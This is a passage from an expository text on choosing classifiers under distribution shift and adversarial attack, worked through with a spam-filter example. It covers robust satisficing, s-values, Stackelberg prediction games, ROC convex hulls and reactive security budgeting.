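The value of that extra capacity depends on how likely the heavier attack is. If the firm is confident that p will stay below 20%, both filters are safe and "medium" is more accurate throughout. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise this problem in *Tough enough?* for long-term policy analysis, where some analysts recommend options that do acceptably well across many futures. They ask whether this advice is plausible only because people tacitly assign probabilities to those futures, which the analysts had said nobody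 could do.

### Robust satisficing

The target rule above says nothing about how badly a filter does once it misses the target. Long, Sim and Zhou (2021), in *Robust Satisficing*, limit the shortfall under every possible distribution. With τ now standing for an acceptable average loss, their model is

$$\min_{f,\;k\ge0}\;k\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_f]\;\le\;\tau+k\,d(Q,\hat P)\quad\text{for every distribution }Q$$

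where ℓ_f is the loss of model f and d(Q, P̂) is the distance from the collected data. The loss must meet the target on the collected data themselves, where the distance is zero. Farther away it may exceed the target, by at most k per unit of distance. Long and colleagues call the smallest possible k the fragility.

For the spam filters, the loss is the error rate and p is the distance from a clean archive. The table uses a target of 9% errors (91% accuracy). Fragility is the largest excess over the target, in percentage points, divided by p.

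| Protection | Largest p that meets the target | Fragility if p can reach 1 | Fragility if p is at most 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.090 | 61 | 37 |
| Medium | **0.192** | 21 | **1** |
| Strong | 0.143 | **6** | 2 |

As attacks increase, "medium" meets the target for longer, but "strong" is less fragile because it does much better when every email is under attack. If attacks can never reach more than 20% of emails, "medium" is less fragile too. Ma and colleagues present robust satisficing as a way to avoid calibrating an uncertainty set. The method needs no radius, but someone still has to decide which distributions are possible, and that decision affects the answer.

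Limiting the shortfall everywhere can lead to decisions that worst-case optimisation would never produce. Long and colleagues give an example with stock at several locations, where an emergency delivery costs twice as much as ordering in advance. Suppose there are ten shops, each may sell up to ten units, ordering in advance costs 1 per unit, and the uncertainty set limits total demand to ten units. Whichever shop the manager stocks, all the demand is in another one in the worst case, so the worst-case solution is to order nothing. If every shop then needs ten units, emergency deliveries cost 200. With a target cost of 50, robust satisficing orders five units for each shop, which reduces the total cost of meeting the same demand to 150, but the manager spends 50 even if nobody buys anything.

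Long and colleagues suggest setting the target τ a chosen percentage above the lowest average loss on the collected data, which resembles a cap on lost accuracy. They find such a target easier to interpret than a radius. They also mention cross-validating τ when data are plentiful, but that would again assume stationarity.

For some models, each target τ corresponds to a radius r that yields the same weights. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (Li, Xu and Zhan, 2024) studies one such case, linear prediction with losses that cannot change faster than a fixed rate. In this case, distributionally robust optimisation minimises the average loss plus r times the size of the weights, while robust satisficing minimises the size of the weights subject to an average loss of at most τ.

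Li and colleagues argue that a poorly chosen target does less harm than a poorly chosen radius. In a simulation with a known shift, the best radius and the best target led to similar errors. When they moved each setting by up to 15% from its best value, the mean squared error rose as high as 0.30 for the radius but only to about 0.125 for the target. This is useful for someone who can roughly guess the right setting. But a 15% mistake in the radius is hard to compare with a 15% mistake in the target, and they found the best values using the shifted data.

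In Ma and colleagues' pricing simulations, the target-based method earned more than the worst-case method when most buyers placed a low value on the product or when plentiful data left little ambiguity, and less otherwise.

### How large a shift would overturn a result

The designer can also leave the target fixed and report how much change each model can bear. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, do this for statistical findings. They look for the smallest shift that would bring a quantity θ, such as the effect of a treatment, to zero:

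$$s=\sup_Q\; e^{-D(Q\|P_D)}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \theta(Q)=0$$

D is the relative entropy from the previous section. An s-value near 1 means that a tiny shift could overturn the finding, and 0 means that no reweighting of the collected cases could. If θ is the mean of a quantity Z, the search over all distributions reduces to a search over a single number t:

$$s=\inf_t\;\mathbb{E}_{P_D}\big[e^{tZ}\big]$$

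For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this gives s = exp(−μ²/2σ²).

Gupta and Rothenhäusler illustrate the measure with Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets with the same regression slope of 0.5 and the same p-value of about 0.002. The s-values of the slope are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0, so equally significant slopes can differ greatly in stability. They also define a directional s-value, which lets only the distribution of chosen variables change. When only the predictor's distribution may shift, the first data set's value drops from 0.465 to 0. The second's stays at 0.63 because its points follow a curve, so the slope depends on which part of the curve the data cover.

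The distinction matters for the spam filters. Let θ be accuracy minus a 90% target, and suppose 1% of archived emails arrived under attack.

| Protection | s-value, any reweighting | s-value, only the share of attacks changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | **0.96** | 0.86 |
| Medium | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Strong | 1.00 | **0.48** |

The filter with the fewest errors in the archive looks the most stable if any emails may become more common, as it did in the wide uncertainty sets of the previous section. The stability ranking reverses if only attacks may become more common.

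Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, though they say the threshold should depend on the expected shift. A value of 0.6 corresponds to a relative entropy of 0.51, which is also the size of the change in language mix caused by the Madrid office. By that standard, "none" is unstable and "medium" barely passes. With no attacks in the archive, the directional s-value would be 0 for all three filters, because no reweighting can create an attack. An analyst could mistake this for perfect stability. This weakness of relative entropy is one reason Long and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance.

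The directional version is more useful for deciding what to measure. Gupta and Rothenhäusler give the example of a job programme tested in New York and planned for Boston. If its estimated benefit is sensitive to participants' ages, the analyst should find out the ages of job seekers in Boston before relying on the estimate.

### Attackers who respond to the choice

The rules above use the same p for every filter, but a stronger filter may discourage attacks. Suppose spammers would attack 50% of emails under "none", 24% under "medium" and 12% under "strong". The filters' accuracies are then 63.5%, 89.8% and 91.2%, and "strong" is best.

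A firm that measures p correctly but treats it as fixed would keep switching between "strong" and "medium", because p changes with the filter. With "strong" in place, the firm observes p = 12%, at which "medium" would be right on 92.9% of emails, so it switches. Spammers then raise p to 24%, at which "strong" would be right on 90.3% of emails and "medium" on 89.8%, so the firm switches back.

The history of spam sent as images shows such responses in practice. Biggio and colleagues recount that filter designers began extracting text from images and blocking known spam images. Spammers added random noise to defeat both methods, and researchers turned to classifiers based on visual features. Image spam later declined, but nobody is sure how much these defences contributed, since images also cost spammers more to produce and send.

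Brückner and Scheffer, in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, model spam filtering as a game between a leader and a follower. The leader, here the designer, commits to a filter, and the follower chooses emails in response to it. The designer solves the game backwards:

1. For each candidate filter h, work out the response a*(h) that would be best for the spammer.
2. Compute the filter's accuracy when spammers respond in that way.
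3. Choose the filter with the highest of these accuracies.

In symbols,

$$\max_h\;\text{accuracy}\big(h,a^*(h)\big),\qquad a^*(h)=\arg\max_a\;\text{spammer's payoff}(h,a)$$

The designer no longer has to forecast p, but must specify the spammer's payoff, including what a delivered message earns and what each change costs, as well as which changes are possible. The game also assumes that the spammer knows the filter. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) studies a version in which both sides move at once, and identifies conditions under which it has a single equilibrium. In this version, the two sides' interests need not be exactly opposed, which is realistic because a spammer gains nothing from a message that passes the filter but is too garbled to sell anything.

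Misjudging the attacker's payoff can lead to a very poor defence. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) considers a defender with a budget of 9 and an attacker who can earn 1 from one target and 10 from another. Each unit of budget spent on a target raises the cost of attacking it by 1. If the attacker wants profit, the best defence spends everything on the richer target, which leaves a profit of 1 from either. But if the attacker wants the highest return per unit spent, that defence leaves the return unlimited, because the other target costs nothing to attack. Splitting the budget in the ratio 1 to 10 would limit the return to about 1.2 on either target.

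### Keeping several models ready

Some decisions can wait until the system is running. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, propose keeping every classifier that might turn out to be best. They plot each one by its false positive rate, FP, on the horizontal axis and its detection rate, TP, on the vertical axis, the usual axes of an ROC graph. Two classifiers have the same expected cost if the line between them has the slope

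$$\frac{TP_2-TP_1}{FP_2-FP_1}=\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}\times\text{share of legitimate cases}}{\text{cost of a miss}\times\text{share of malicious cases}}$$

A classifier is best for some combination of costs and class shares only if it lies on the upper-left boundary of the convex hull of the points on the ROC plot, so the designer can discard the rest. Once the system is in use, the operator calculates the slope from the current costs and class shares and switches to the classifier that matches it.

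A rough idea of the costs may be enough to choose a classifier. Suppose that legitimate cases are five times as common as fraudulent ones, a false alarm costs $10 to $20 and a missed fraud costs $200 to $250. The slope then lies between 0.2 and 0.5. In one of Provost and Fawcett's examples, a single classifier is best over that whole range, but three different classifiers are each best for part of the range from 0.5 to 3. If the range is unknown, the operator can respond to feedback by moving along the hull, towards fewer alarms when there are too many.

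Keeping several classifiers can be useful because a single one rarely seems to be best everywhere. Provost and Fawcett cite a study of six medical data sets in which no classifier was best under all conditions. In their own work with a colleague, only one of ten data sets had a classifier that was.

The method assumes that each classifier's detection and false positive rates stay the same in use, which holds under pure label shift but not under evasion. For attacks, the designer could instead plot clean accuracy against accuracy under attack. "None", "medium" and "strong" all lie on the hull of that plot, and the slope depends on p. The points are still only as reliable as the simulated attack. Switching by the latest p can also start the cycle described above.

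### Reacting after an attack

Security experts usually advise designers to anticipate attacks rather than wait for them. Biggio and colleagues argue that this forces the attacker to spend more time and skill on each new method, so the system stays secure for longer. However, Barth and colleagues show that a defender who learns from attacks can do almost as well as one who planned ahead.

In their model, an attack is a path through a network of steps, such as breaking into a web server and then into the database behind it. The defender divides a budget B among the steps, and spending on a step raises its cost to the attacker. The reactive defender begins without knowing which steps exist. After each attack, it moves some of the budget towards the steps that the attacker used, taking account of all earlier attacks as well as the latest. If there are E possible steps, all equally hard to defend,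 the attacker's average profit over T attacks exceeds the profit against the best fixed defence by at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln E}{2T}}+\frac{B(\ln E+1)}{T}$$

With 100 steps, this is about 21% of the budget after 100 attacks and 1.6% after 10,000. The result holds even if the attacker knows how the defender allocates the budget.

Reacting can also be better than planning. If an attacker wants only one of ten similar targets and the defender doesn't know which, a defender who plans ahead has to spread the budget over all ten. A reactive defender soon learns where to spend it. If a program had five equally serious flaws, a reactive defender would concentrate on the ones that attackers exploit.

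The same kind of learning can choose among the three filters. The firm starts with equal weights, picks a filter at random with probability proportional to its weight, and lowers a filter's weight whenever it gets a labelled email wrong. By the general theorem that Barth and colleagues build on, the expected error rate over 10,000 labelled emails is at most about 0.75 percentage points above that of the best single filter in hindsight. This comparison uses the emails that spammers actually sent, so it cannot show how many attacks the "strong" filter would have deterred if the firm had used it all along.

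Barth and colleagues say their result requires a defender who observes the attacks, can move the budget without penalty, and survives each attack. A filter that lets disguised spam through unnoticed fails the first condition, and a defence that takes a year to build fails the second.

A firm can compare the harm done before it reacts to an attack with the harm from permanent protection. Suppose it receives 10,000 ordinary emails a day, and each new campaign sends 1,000 disguised ones before the firm can switch filters. "None" gets 700 of these wrong and "medium" 300, so waiting causes 400 extra mistakes per campaign. Using "medium" all the time causes 100 extra mistakes a day on ordinary mail. If all mistakes are equally harmful, waiting is better unless campaigns come more often than every four days. If a missed attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, waiting is better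 only if campaigns come less often than every 400 days.

This calculation requires a forecast of how often campaigns will come, and it makes sense only if the firm can survive the loss. If a single email could let an attacker destroy the firm's records, a low average loss over many campaigns is not reassuring. Barth and colleagues write that after a catastrophic attack there is no "next round" in which the defender can use what it has learned.
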